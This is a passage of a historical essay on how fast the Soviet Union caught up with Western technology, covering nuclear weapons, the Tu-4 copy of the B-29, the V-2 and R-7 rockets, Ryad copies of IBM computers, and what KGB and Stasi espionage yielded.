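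The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer models left out important physics and that a newcomer needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of bomb design and given up. But many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say that their skills would fade without tests. MacKenzie points out that their colleagues who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. The designers had mostly worked on compact modern warheads, which leave much less room for error than a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

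The strongest evidence against the thesis that the essential knowledge cannot be written down is that the first test seems to have worked in every country that followed the United States. If the thesis were true, some of those tests should have failed. America's second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, had the files from Los Alamos and still failed in its first three tests, but it was deliberately trying new designs.

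In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, to see how much outsiders could work out. They produced a workable design in under three years, but they never had to build anything, and they had expert help. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, they wrote out any test they wanted to run, and experienced designers calculated what would have happened.

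Long programmes are therefore weak evidence that bombs are hard to design. Every country after the United States had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while designing its bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie accepts this, and says that these histories can't be used to estimate how many months or years design takes. They do show that documents left a great deal of work to do, and that capable engineers with enough money could always do it.

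### Hydrogen bombs and missiles

In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen. The modern type has two stages, and the first compresses the fuel in the second. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a warhead from one continent to another. Later multiple-warhead missiles could send each warhead to a separate target. Both countries' rocket programmes built on Germany's wartime V-2. The table shows who reached each milestone first.

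| Milestone | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
| ICBM, first flight over intercontinental range | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| First satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
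| ICBM, in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months |
| First person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under a month |
| Multiple-warhead ICBM, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Choosing a different milestone can change the lag a lot. Ord's table, adapted from one by Nick Bostrom, dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, which would cut the lag to nine months. He notes that the 1953 device used some fusion but got most of its power from fission. The American device of 1952 was not a usable weapon, since it weighed about as much as a railway locomotive. The Soviet Union was 15 months ahead of the United States in flying an ICBM but four months behind in putting one into service.

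The shortest lags have little to do with copying. Both governments had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites, and when the Soviet satellite went up, the American army already had a rocket that could probably have launched one. The four-month lag was roughly the time it took to get permission and prepare the launch. The United States had also been working on human spaceflight since 1958, so it did not need to learn anything from the Soviet flight to follow it 23 days later.

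Copying does not seem to explain how the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb either. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, and American scientists proposed the two-stage design only in 1951. Historians have found no good evidence that spies passed it on, yet the Soviet Union followed faster than it had with the atomic bomb. It already had the reactors, the laboratories and the people. MacKenzie suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, because three of the four countries that followed the United States took that step faster. China took under three years, compared with more than seven for the United States.

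The Soviet Union took longest over multiple warheads, which needed small bombs, precise guidance and compact computers.

### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

For most of its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The usable stockpile was smaller still. When David Lilienthal took over the new Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, he found one usable bomb and hardly anyone who could assemble more from the parts in store.

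In 1948 the air force also had only about thirty bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, and they needed bases in Europe, Asia or the Middle East to reach Soviet cities and return. That summer, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States made a show of sending B-29 bombers to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe, where few American troops remained.

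Political choices kept the arsenal small and limited its use. Truman would not give the armed forces custody of the bombs, and in 1946 his government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have had to accept inspections before the United States gave up its weapons. The monopoly did not make Stalin noticeably more cautious in Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Berlin blockade began in June.

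### The case that it could have

Some people at the time thought the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons and threaten war if the Soviets refused.

The question came up again in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. JoshuaFox argued that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while its enemy was off balance. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have led Stalin to seize the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's findings support Lumifer, since the committee was considering a much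 larger attack.

The better argument for the opposing view is that the United States chose to have so few bombs. Its stockpile grew from 13 to 170 in two years once the government made building bombs a priority and tests in 1948 showed how to get more bombs from the same material. If the government had started in 1945, it might have had hundreds by 1948. The American lead also outlasted the monopoly. By common estimates, the Soviet Union did not have 170 bombs until about 1955, six years after the United States, although its first test came only four years after the American one.

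A larger arsenal might have been enough to destroy the Soviet Union as an industrial power, but it would not have enabled the United States to occupy the country. American voters, who had just demanded the return of their troops, would also have had to support killing millions of people in a former ally. Another commenter, Larks, observed that a state offered an even chance of world domination or destruction would probably decline, while a less cautious actor might accept.

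Russell's plan was more modest, because it needed only a credible threat to stop the Soviet programme. But American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and did not expect a Soviet bomb until about 1953.

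## Soviet copies of the B-29 bomber and the V-2 rocket

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union made almost part-by-part copies of the B-29, the American bomber that dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, and the V-2, the German rocket that was the first long-range ballistic missile. The copied bomber first flew in May 1947, four years and eight months after the original. The copied rocket made its first successful flight in October 1948, six years after the German one. By then both designs were going out of date. In 1957 the engineers who had copied the rocket were ahead of the United States, but Soviet bomber designers were still behind.

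### The order to copy

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that the Soviet government first heard of the B-29 in June 1943 from Eddie Rickenbacker, a talkative American fighter ace visiting the country. It asked for the bomber under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies, but received none. Bayou Renaissance Man's *A compelling story from aviation history* (2014), a blog post, recounts that Soviet officials also tried to slip the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft, but the Americans noticed and were amused.

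On 29 July 1944 a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed there later, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and their aircraft. It secretly let the airmen leave through Iran but kept the bombers.

Andrei Tupolev, a leading Soviet aircraft designer, was already working on a heavy bomber, but the project was behind schedule and the plane lacked modern bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead and gave him two years. Tupolev had good reason to take the deadline seriously, since he had been imprisoned from 1937 to 1941 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany.

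Stalin wanted an exact copy of the B-29 because he expected one change to lead to many others. A heavier pump, for example, might need a stronger bracket, which would shift the aircraft's balance. Suppliers lobbied to use equipment they already made, but Tupolev made them match the American sample. His deputy Leonid Kerber recalled that engineers needed a high-ranking general's permission to use Soviet parachutes.

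### Inches into millimetres

Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept a second as a reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They measured, weighed, photographed and described every part, and analysed its materials. According to Wikipedia's *Tupolev Tu-4*, the work involved 900 factories and research institutes and produced 105,000 drawings.

The aluminium skin was a problem because American mills rolled sheets to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled them to metric sizes. A sheet a sixteenth of an inch thick, for example, measures 1.5875 mm. Always rounding up would have made the bomber too heavy, and always rounding down might have caused some parts to fail, so Soviet engineers worked out how strong each part had to be and chose a thicker or thinner sheet accordingly. The finished Tu-4 came within 1% of its planned weight. Soviet plants also had to learn to make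 alloys, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants they had never produced.

Tupolev used the Soviet ASh-73TK engine instead of copying the American one. It produced 2,300 horsepower and had some of the same early faults, including fires. Soviet factories had for years been building and adapting engines under licence from Wright, the American company that designed the B-29's engines. One of the hardest parts of the aircraft therefore drew on know-how that the Soviet Union had acquired legally, long before it copied the bomber.

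The gun controls were probably harder to copy. The B-29's crew sat in pressurised compartments, so the gunners aimed the guns remotely, and analogue computers worked out where each gun should point. Many of the parts were new to Soviet industry, but the team reproduced the system and replaced the American machine guns with larger Soviet cannon.

People at the main factory, in Kazan, worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, just before the deadline. When three appeared at a Moscow air show that August, Western observers hoped that they were the three interned B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft flew past, a passenger version that Tupolev had built from the same design, suggesting that the Soviets had copied the bomber.

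The B-29 first flew in September 1942, so more than half of the 56-month lag had passed before Stalin gave his order. The copying took 23 months. Boeing took about two years from its prototype contract to a first flight, so having a finished aircraft to take apart saved the Soviet Union little time. The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, because his first aircraft came off a production line and Boeing's was a hand-built prototype. Still, Mansfield's commercial imitators were faster than the inventor on average, and they already had suppliers who could make the parts.

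The B-29 went into combat in June 1944. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s in its bomber regiments, so the lag in entering service was about as long as the lag in first flight, or slightly longer.

### What the Tu-4 was worth

The Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver its new atomic bomb. A Tu-4 dropped a live atomic bomb in a test on 18 October 1951. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that without the Tu-4 the country could not have delivered nuclear weapons for many years. That may be too strong, since Tupolev would presumably have finished his own bomber eventually, though without the American electronics to learn from.

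The Tu-4 was useful as a weapon for only a short time. In the same month as the bomb test, MiG-15 jet fighters shot down several B-29s over Korea, and the American air force stopped flying the bombers by day. American jets could have done the same to the Tu-4, which also lacked the range to reach most American cities and return.

The larger benefit was to industry. The magazine credits the project with modernizing the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts supplier. It offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible. A designer normally works around what his suppliers can make. Tupolev had to match the sample B-29, so when nobody in the country knew how to make a component, the suppliers had to learn.

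Copying the B-29 does not seem to have shortened the Soviet lag in bombers. Boeing flew its first jet bomber, the B-47, in December 1947, seven months after the first Tu-4 flew. Tupolev's comparable jet, the Tu-16, followed in April 1952, 52 months later, which is close to the 56-month lag for the B-29. However, the Soviet Union designed the Tu-16 itself, and it might have fallen much further behind if its factories had still worked to 1944 standards.

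### German factories and German specialists

Soviet engineers had less to work from when they copied the V-2. Wernher von Braun, who led its development, surrendered to the Americans with most of his senior colleagues. The Americans also emptied much of the underground factory in central Germany before handing the area over to the Soviet army. They captured about 100 rockets, and Soviet teams recovered roughly a fifth as many, according to *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA (Siddiqi, 2000).

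The Soviet teams found more than fifty new combustion chambers in an underground depot, fifteen railway cars full of equipment, and a set of drawings in Czechoslovakia. Boris Chertok, an engineer who later described the work in his memoir *Rockets and People*, ran an institute that reconstructed the guidance system. He sent agents into the American zone to recruit specialists with offers of good pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany. His best recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to the head of von Braun's guidance laboratory. The Germans obtained missing parts from the western zones in exchange for food, tobacco and alcohol.

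The offer to stay in Germany lasted about a year. In May 1946 Stalin signed a secret order to move all the missile work to the Soviet Union. Early on 22 October, soldiers woke the specialists and told them to pack. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* puts the number deported at up to 7,000, including families. Only about 150 were rocket specialists, and most of the other specialists worked on aircraft or nuclear technology.

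Just under a year later, on 18 October 1947, the Soviet Union launched its first V-2 from Kapustin Yar, a new test range near Stalingrad. It flew 207 km and landed 30 km off course. The second veered towards the city of Saratov, and two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, helped find the fault in its guidance. Of the 11 rockets launched that autumn, five reached their targets. The United States had fired its first V-2 from American soil 18 months before the first Soviet launch.

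### Building the R-1

These rockets contained mostly German parts. The next was the R-1, a V-2 made in Soviet factories with a redesigned tail and instrument compartment. Sergei Korolev, its chief designer, warned his superiors that they could not produce it simply by copying the German rocket and substituting Soviet materials. The project involved 35 research institutes and 18 factories, which had to learn how to make large sheets of magnesium alloy, store and transport liquid oxygen, and weld to a new standard. At Korolev's institute near Moscow, the roofs leaked, and one engineer remembered that it was colder inside the workshops than outside.

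The first R-1 to leave the launch pad, in September 1948, swung 51 degrees off course and landed 10 km away. The first success came on 10 October, with a flight of 288 km. Nine of the 12 rockets in that series flew properly, but only one landed in the 16 by 8 km target area. A year later, 17 out of 20 landed in the target area, although Siddiqi cites another source that suggests only nine did. The army formally adopted the R-1 in November 1950, six years after Germany began firing V-2s at London and Paris.

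Korolev thought the R-1 was a waste of time. By January 1947 he was asking to build the R-2, a better rocket with twice the range. Stalin wanted his engineers to copy first because he believed this was the quickest way to absorb foreign innovations. In April 1948 the government approved the R-1 for production and allowed only experimental work on the R-2.

When Korolev launched 12 R-2s in late 1950, none met its main objectives. Engines and guidance failed, and warheads went astray. This supports Stalin's view that Soviet industry needed to practise on a design that was known to work. But Korolev might have found and fixed the same faults two years earlier if he had been allowed to start then.

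The two men got some of both policies. Korolev's team kept developing its own ideas while it copied, whereas Soviet computer makers later largely gave up their own designs to copy IBM's, with worse results. Korolev and Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines, had also worked on rockets in the 1930s, before their arrests in Stalin's purges, so they could see the V-2's flaws as well as how it worked.

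### From the R-1 to the R-7

| Missile | Range | First launch | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | 270 km | 1948 | Soviet-made copy of the V-2 |
| R-2 | 600 km | 1950 | Warhead separates, and one fuel tank doubles as the missile's body |
| R-5 | 1,200 km | 1953 | Both tanks double as the body |
| R-7 | 8,000 km | 1957 | Four boosters around a central rocket |

The R-2's extra range came mostly from saving weight. The V-2 fell on its target in one piece, so the whole rocket had to survive the heat of re-entry. The R-2's warhead separated in flight, so only the warhead needed protection. The V-2 also carried its tanks inside an outer shell, whereas the wall of the R-2's alcohol tank was part of the shell. These changes helped double the range while adding only about 500 kg to the empty rocket's weight.

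The Soviets had less success improving the V-2's engine. For the R-3, a missile meant to fly 3,000 km, Glushko planned to scale up the V-2's combustion chamber to produce 120 tonnes of thrust, almost five times as much as the original. The R-3 never flew, and on the R-7 he gave each engine four smaller chambers instead.

The R-7's layout came from another Soviet engineer, Mikhail Tikhonravov. From 1947 his group studied reaching very long ranges by tying several rockets together and lighting them all on the ground, which avoided starting an engine in the near-vacuum at high altitude. When he presented the idea to the Academy of Artillery Sciences in July 1948, one senior officer suggested that his institute must be short of work if it had turned to fantasy. Korolev, who was in the audience, told Tikhonravov that they had serious things to discuss.

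The R-7 missile gave the Soviet Union its 15-month lead in intercontinental flight and launched the first satellite. Soviet rocketry had gone from six years behind Germany to ahead of the United States in under a decade.

The Soviet lead in long-range rockets in 1957 came partly from copying and partly from weakness in bombers. Vasily Mishin, Korolev's deputy, recalled that the United States had less need of such rockets because its bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe. The Tu-4 could not threaten the United States in the same way, so Stalin had a stronger reason to pay for long-range rockets.

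### How much the Germans mattered

In 1957 a NATO official reportedly said of the Soviet missile, "We captured the wrong Germans." Siddiqi writes that the Western popular press treated early Soviet successes as an extension of German work, while Russian historians played down the German contribution.

Siddiqi calls the German recruits indispensable to the Soviet engineers in learning to build, produce and test the V-2, although none of them had played a major role in designing it. They filled gaps in the documents, diagnosed the guidance fault of 1947 and built a machine that simulated a rocket's flight path. War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls the 1947 launches disastrous and argues that the programme still relied heavily on German guidance specialists afterwards.

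The Soviet managers did not invite any Germans to the R-1 launches in 1948. Accuracy was poor that year but improved sharply in 1949, again with Soviet crews. By then most of the Germans were on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they designed missiles that nobody built. Their G-1 competed with Korolev's R-2, and the institute's council rejected the German design in December 1948. Korolev, who saw the Germans as rivals, had opposed bringing them to the Soviet Union. From 1950 they had no access to secret material, and almost all had gone home by the end of 1953.

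The disagreement is mainly about whether the Germans' unbuilt designs influenced the R-7. Smithsonian magazine reports that the historian Olaf Przybilski sees a striking resemblance between the cone-shaped missiles the Germans proposed and the tapering shape of the R-7. Korolev could have borrowed the idea when he went to the island in October 1949 for a briefing on one of these missiles, the G-4. Chertok, who had favoured bringing the Germans over, wrote that the R-7 had no German "birth marks". Willy Ley, a German-born colleague of von Braun's, also thought the Germans had introduced no innovations.

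A similar shape is weak evidence of German influence, since two teams working on the same problem may well arrive at it separately. The booster arrangement matters more to how the R-7 worked, and Tikhonravov's group had described it by December 1947. German work probably still influenced some details. For example, after the R-2 failures of 1950, Soviet engineers built an electronic simulator based directly on Hoch's work.

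The American programme is rough evidence that the Germans did not decide the race. The United States had von Braun and most of his senior staff, far better equipment and five times as many captured rockets, but the Soviet Union still flew an intercontinental missile first. The Germans probably helped Korolev most in 1946 and 1947, when his engineers were learning to build a rocket that the Germans already knew how to make.

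## Soviet copies of IBM computers, and what industrial espionage yielded

Soviet engineers who started by copying a German rocket overtook the United States within a decade, but those who copied IBM's computers never caught up. The first copies reached customers in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals, and the next generation was almost as late. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union and East Germany were spying heavily on Western industry. Economists have used the East German secret service's thorough records to estimate what its spying was worth.

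### Soviet computers before the copy

The Soviet Union started out close behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, was working in 1951, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979). A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory along with its data, as modern computers do. Britain had built one in 1949 and the United States in 1950, but no other country in continental Europe had one yet.

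Over the next decade the Soviet Union fell behind, largely because its planners saw little need for large numbers of computers. Both countries had first built them for scientific and engineering calculations. American companies then found a much bigger market in payrolls, stock records and other office work. Firms like IBM already sold punched-card machines to offices, so they had salesmen, repairmen and customers in place, while the Soviet Union had no such industry.

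The M-20, a vacuum-tube computer used by the Soviet military, went into production in 1958 or 1959, just as American firms were switching to transistors. A transistor version followed in late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, which would make part of the lag a choice.

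The best Soviet machine was the BESM-6, which went into production in 1965. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other mass-produced Soviet computer. But it was much less powerful than the American CDC 6600 of 1963–64, and slow memory and unreliable tape drives and printers limited it further. Soviet factories built just over 150 in 12 years.

Customers also had to write most of their own software and do their own repairs. They usually programmed in machine language, the numeric code of a particular processor, and altered their machines to suit themselves, so two institutes with the same model often could not share a program.

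### Choosing IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software. IBM had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union's own family of mutually compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, came out at about the same time, but it was hard to program and badly suited to office work. Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000.

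Accounts differ on when the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior member of the Academy of Sciences leaked the decision about ten years earlier, but the official history dates it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with its East European allies. The first official statement about the project came in December 1967. The partners named the new family the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials, but most people called it Ryad, Russian for "series".

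Software was a major reason to copy IBM. New machines that used IBM's instruction set (the basic operations a processor can carry out) could run programs that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars and tens of thousands of years of work. Much of this software was easy to get because several Soviet bloc countries had legally bought small System/360 machines, which entitled them to join IBM's main user group and swap programs with American companies.

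The System/360 was also known to work. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) suggests that avoiding risk mattered even more to the Soviets than the software did. East Germany, which was already copying IBM, also pushed for the System/360.

Others objected, partly out of national pride. Poland wanted to keep its own line of computers, which followed a British design, and Romania preferred to work with France. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the MESM and the BESM-6, reportedly argued that the IBM design was already old. He and Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural machines, are said to have favoured a partnership with the British company ICL. A partnership would have let Soviet engineers question the machines' designers. Goodman considers personal contact a very effective way to transfer technology, and Soviet computing had hardly any of it.

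### How the copies worked

The abstract of Davis and Goodman (1978), *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, calls Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. Ryad was a looser copy than Tupolev's version of the B-29, because its engineers reproduced what IBM's computers did, including the instruction set and data formats, but used different circuits. According to the CIA, IBM's public and confidential technical documents helped them more than the IBM machines they acquired.

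The Soviets tried to copy some of the chips exactly, and their first versions of a Texas Instruments family had circuit diagrams identical to the American ones. After production problems, later versions had an extra transistor to reach a comparable speed. American factories got the same effect by adding traces of gold to a precise part of the chip, which Soviet factories probably could not yet do.

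Published sources could also mislead Soviet designers. Western engineers had written enthusiastically about circuit boards with many layers, and the designers of one large model, the ES-1050, used 12. American designers had meanwhile become less keen because each extra layer meant more faulty boards, and they typically used no more than four for comparable circuits.

Adapting IBM's software took much longer than the Soviets expected. The lowest level of IBM's code depended on the timing of IBM's circuits, so it was practically useless on Ryad machines and programmers had to rewrite it. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Young programmers found the work tedious. The commands stayed in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

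Better components seem to have made a large difference. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* compares the Soviet ES-1022, which used Soviet chips, with the Polish ES-1032, which used chips from the Texas Instruments family. The Polish machine ran 180,000 operations a second, against 80,000 for the Soviet one, even though its designers finished it a year earlier. The museum attributes the gap entirely to component quality, since both machines had the same architecture. That is too strong, because a modified Soviet model reached 200,000 operations a second in 1976 with mostly similar Soviet chips.

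### Whether the lag shrank

Each lag in the table runs from IBM's announcement to the first deliveries in the Soviet bloc. The Ural-10 was a Soviet design, but Goodman considers the IBM 1400 series its real counterpart. For the last row, the CIA only suspected which IBM machines the Soviets were copying.

| IBM generation | Announced | Soviet-bloc counterpart | First delivered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
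| 1400 series | 1959 | Ural-10 | 1965 | 6 years |
| System/360 | 1964 | Ryad-1 | 1972 | 8 years |
| System/370 | 1970 | Ryad-2 | 1977 | 7 years |
| 303X and 4300 | 1977 and 1979 | Ryad-3 | About 1984 | 5 to 7 years |

By this measure copying neither closed the gap nor widened it much. But measuring by first deliveries understates the Soviet lag. The factory initially made only a small batch of the ES-1020, the first Soviet model, and within two months it was redesigning the machine. IBM introduced virtual memory, the main new feature of the System/370, in 1972. Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the computer has by moving data to and from a disk. Soviet Ryad-2 machines were still shipping without it in late 1979.

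The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) adds about four years to the lag to account for quantity, quality and price, which puts an ordinary Soviet user 11 or 12 years behind an American one. Computers were improving so fast that even a constant lag meant a large gap in performance. If the performance a given sum could buy doubled every three years, a buyer seven years behind got a fifth as much for the same money.

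The pattern was similar for microprocessors, which put a computer's central processor on one chip or a few. The CIA matched several Soviet microprocessors to American models.

| American microprocessor | Soviet counterpart | Earliest known date | Lag estimated by the CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 years |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 years |

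Intel launched the 8086 in 1978, so the Soviet lag for that chip looks closer to five years. The Soviet version of its predecessor, the 8080, appeared in 1978, four years after the original. The CIA put the lag for memory chips at three to five years. These differences are too small, and the dates too rough, to show a trend.

Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips.

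American analysts mostly expected the lag to grow. In 1980 the CIA predicted that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years. In a 1985 report, it expected only a slight increase. The CIA's later *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cites Western experts who put the lag in information technology at five to ten years or more, so the 1980 forecast may have overestimated it.

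The Soviet Union was doing better in weapons technology. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, quoted in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, found that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies and were generally about five years behind. In the Fortune article *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, Gannes (1985) also thought the Soviets had been good at catching up since 1945, but warned that they might fall further behind in microelectronics.

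### Why copying did not close the gap

The commercial imitators Mansfield studied took 70% as long as the innovator on average. The Soviet bloc took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to develop them, and it started some time after their launch. By the time each copy was ready, IBM had introduced the next generation. To catch up, the Soviets would have had to copy much faster than IBM invented, or start designing the next machine before they had seen IBM's.

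Copying also made it harder to switch to another design, because once Soviet customers had programs for IBM-compatible machines, the next Soviet computer had to be compatible as well. Meanwhile, IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into confidential code inside the machine, and the CIA expected the Soviets to try to steal that code.

Low output also slowed progress at Soviet chip factories. A factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, improves as engineers find out which steps cause faults. American manufacturers told the CIA that much of their progress came from making chips in huge numbers, which exposed bad steps quickly. A Soviet factory that made a thousandth as many had far fewer faults to learn from.

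Buying a whole factory did not always enable the Soviet Union to make the product in quantity. A Japanese company sold it a plant to make plated-wire memory, an expensive type that withstood radiation, and handed the plant over in Yerevan in December 1976, the year the company stopped making the product itself. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, so the absorptive capacity that the Soviet Union lacked was several steps back in the supply chain.

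Soviet factories also had little reason to help their customers. Their most important target was usually the number of processors they built, so printers, disk drives and repairs came second. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan used its ES-1020 for three hours a day instead of the expected 15 because the computer kept overheating in a room without air conditioning.

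Many accounts also blame the decision to copy IBM for the decline of Soviet computer design, and they are partly right. The CIA noted that Soviet programmers did not deeply understand why IBM's operating systems were built as they were, and translating someone else's code was a poor way to learn. But independent design did not disappear. Lebedev's old institute later developed the Elbrus, a powerful scientific computer whose architecture resembled that of an American machine first delivered in 1970. The institute built five to ten a year from 1979, and most of those the CIA heard about had one processor instead of the planned maximum of ten. Designers who worked outside the Ryad programme had to use the same Soviet chips, and they were not obviously closer to the technological frontier than those who worked on it.

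Japan is the best evidence that copying IBM could work. Japanese companies also built machines that could run System/360 software, and Goodman calls them the most successful users of the policy. They had good suppliers, and their customers could buy elsewhere. The Soviet Union also benefited. By 1979 the bloc had several thousand Ryad computers, and for the first time ordinary users could get disk storage and printers that handled the Cyrillic alphabet. Under the older policy, the bloc might well have been further behind.

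### What the KGB collected

The Soviet Union had a large organisation for covertly obtaining Western technology. In 1970 the KGB, its main intelligence agency, created Directorate T to study Western research, with an operating arm called Line X (Oleson 2024). Some American officials suspected how big the effort was, but they had no documents until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence photographs of 4,000 KGB documents. That summer President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov, whom the French called "Farewell", according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996), written by an American official who worked on the response.

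The heads of Soviet defence industries drew up lists of the Western products they wanted. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) passed the lists to the intelligence agencies with money to fill the orders. A 1985 press account, *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, compared the commission to a mail-order catalogue.

The US Department of Defense's white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) claimed that Western technology helped 5,000 Soviet projects a year, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. It said the technology let engineers skip or greatly shorten stages of research in 27% of these projects, raised the technical level of the product in 66%, prompted the start of 5% and changed the direction of the other 2%. The Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the Soviets were advancing their military programmes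 by several years.

These figures are hard to interpret. They imply that about 1,350 projects a year saved research time, but a project could count whether it saved a week or three years. The Reagan administration also had a reason to stress the damage because it wanted tighter export controls. The estimate that atomic spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years is easier to interpret because it concerns a single project with known dates. In computing, Goodman thought that open and secret Soviet collection had little effect before Ryad, except in a very narrow technical sense.

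The Americans also learned from the Farewell documents what the KGB was trying to acquire, and so what to tamper with. In a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004), William Safire wrote that sabotaged software supplied by the CIA had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, and he published the story more than twenty years after the supposed event. No independent evidence has confirmed the explosion. It is easier to believe that the CIA passed on some faulty designs. Even a few would have been a nuisance, because Soviet engineers would have had to test everything else they received.

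### What the Stasi's reports were worth

East Germany offers much better evidence of what spying achieves. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the reports its informants sent from the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the reports from 1970 to 1989 to test whether stolen information made East German industry more productive.

They matched the flow of information to individual industries, such as electronics and chemicals, and compared each industry's total factor productivity in East and West Germany. Total factor productivity is the output from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when firms use better methods and not merely more machines. If spying worked, an East German industry should have gained on its West German counterpart after receiving more information.

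Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American think tank ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. On that figure, the ratio would have been about 4.2 without the spying. Two decades of very successful espionage therefore kept East Germany from falling further behind, but most of the gap remained.

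Most of the gain came from a small number of high-quality reports. It was also larger in industries already closer to the West German level, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict. The earlier version of the paper found the biggest effect in electronics, where spying raised productivity by 41%. East Germany also made some of the best Ryad computers. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and the CIA thought East German engineers had benefited from access to technology in West Germany.

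The main difficulty is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If it concentrated on industries that the government also favoured with investment or better managers, those policies may explain some of the gain. Glitz and Meyersson report that their result held up in many versions of the analysis, but they could not run an experiment. The headline figure also rose from 10.3% in the 2017 version, by ITIF's account, to 13.3% in the published one.

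Glitz and Meyersson found signs that spying displaced some of East Germany's own research. A manager who could order a Western design through the Stasi had less reason to pay for a laboratory. Doing less research could have made later spying less useful, because the industries that gained most from stolen information were those that already knew a good deal.

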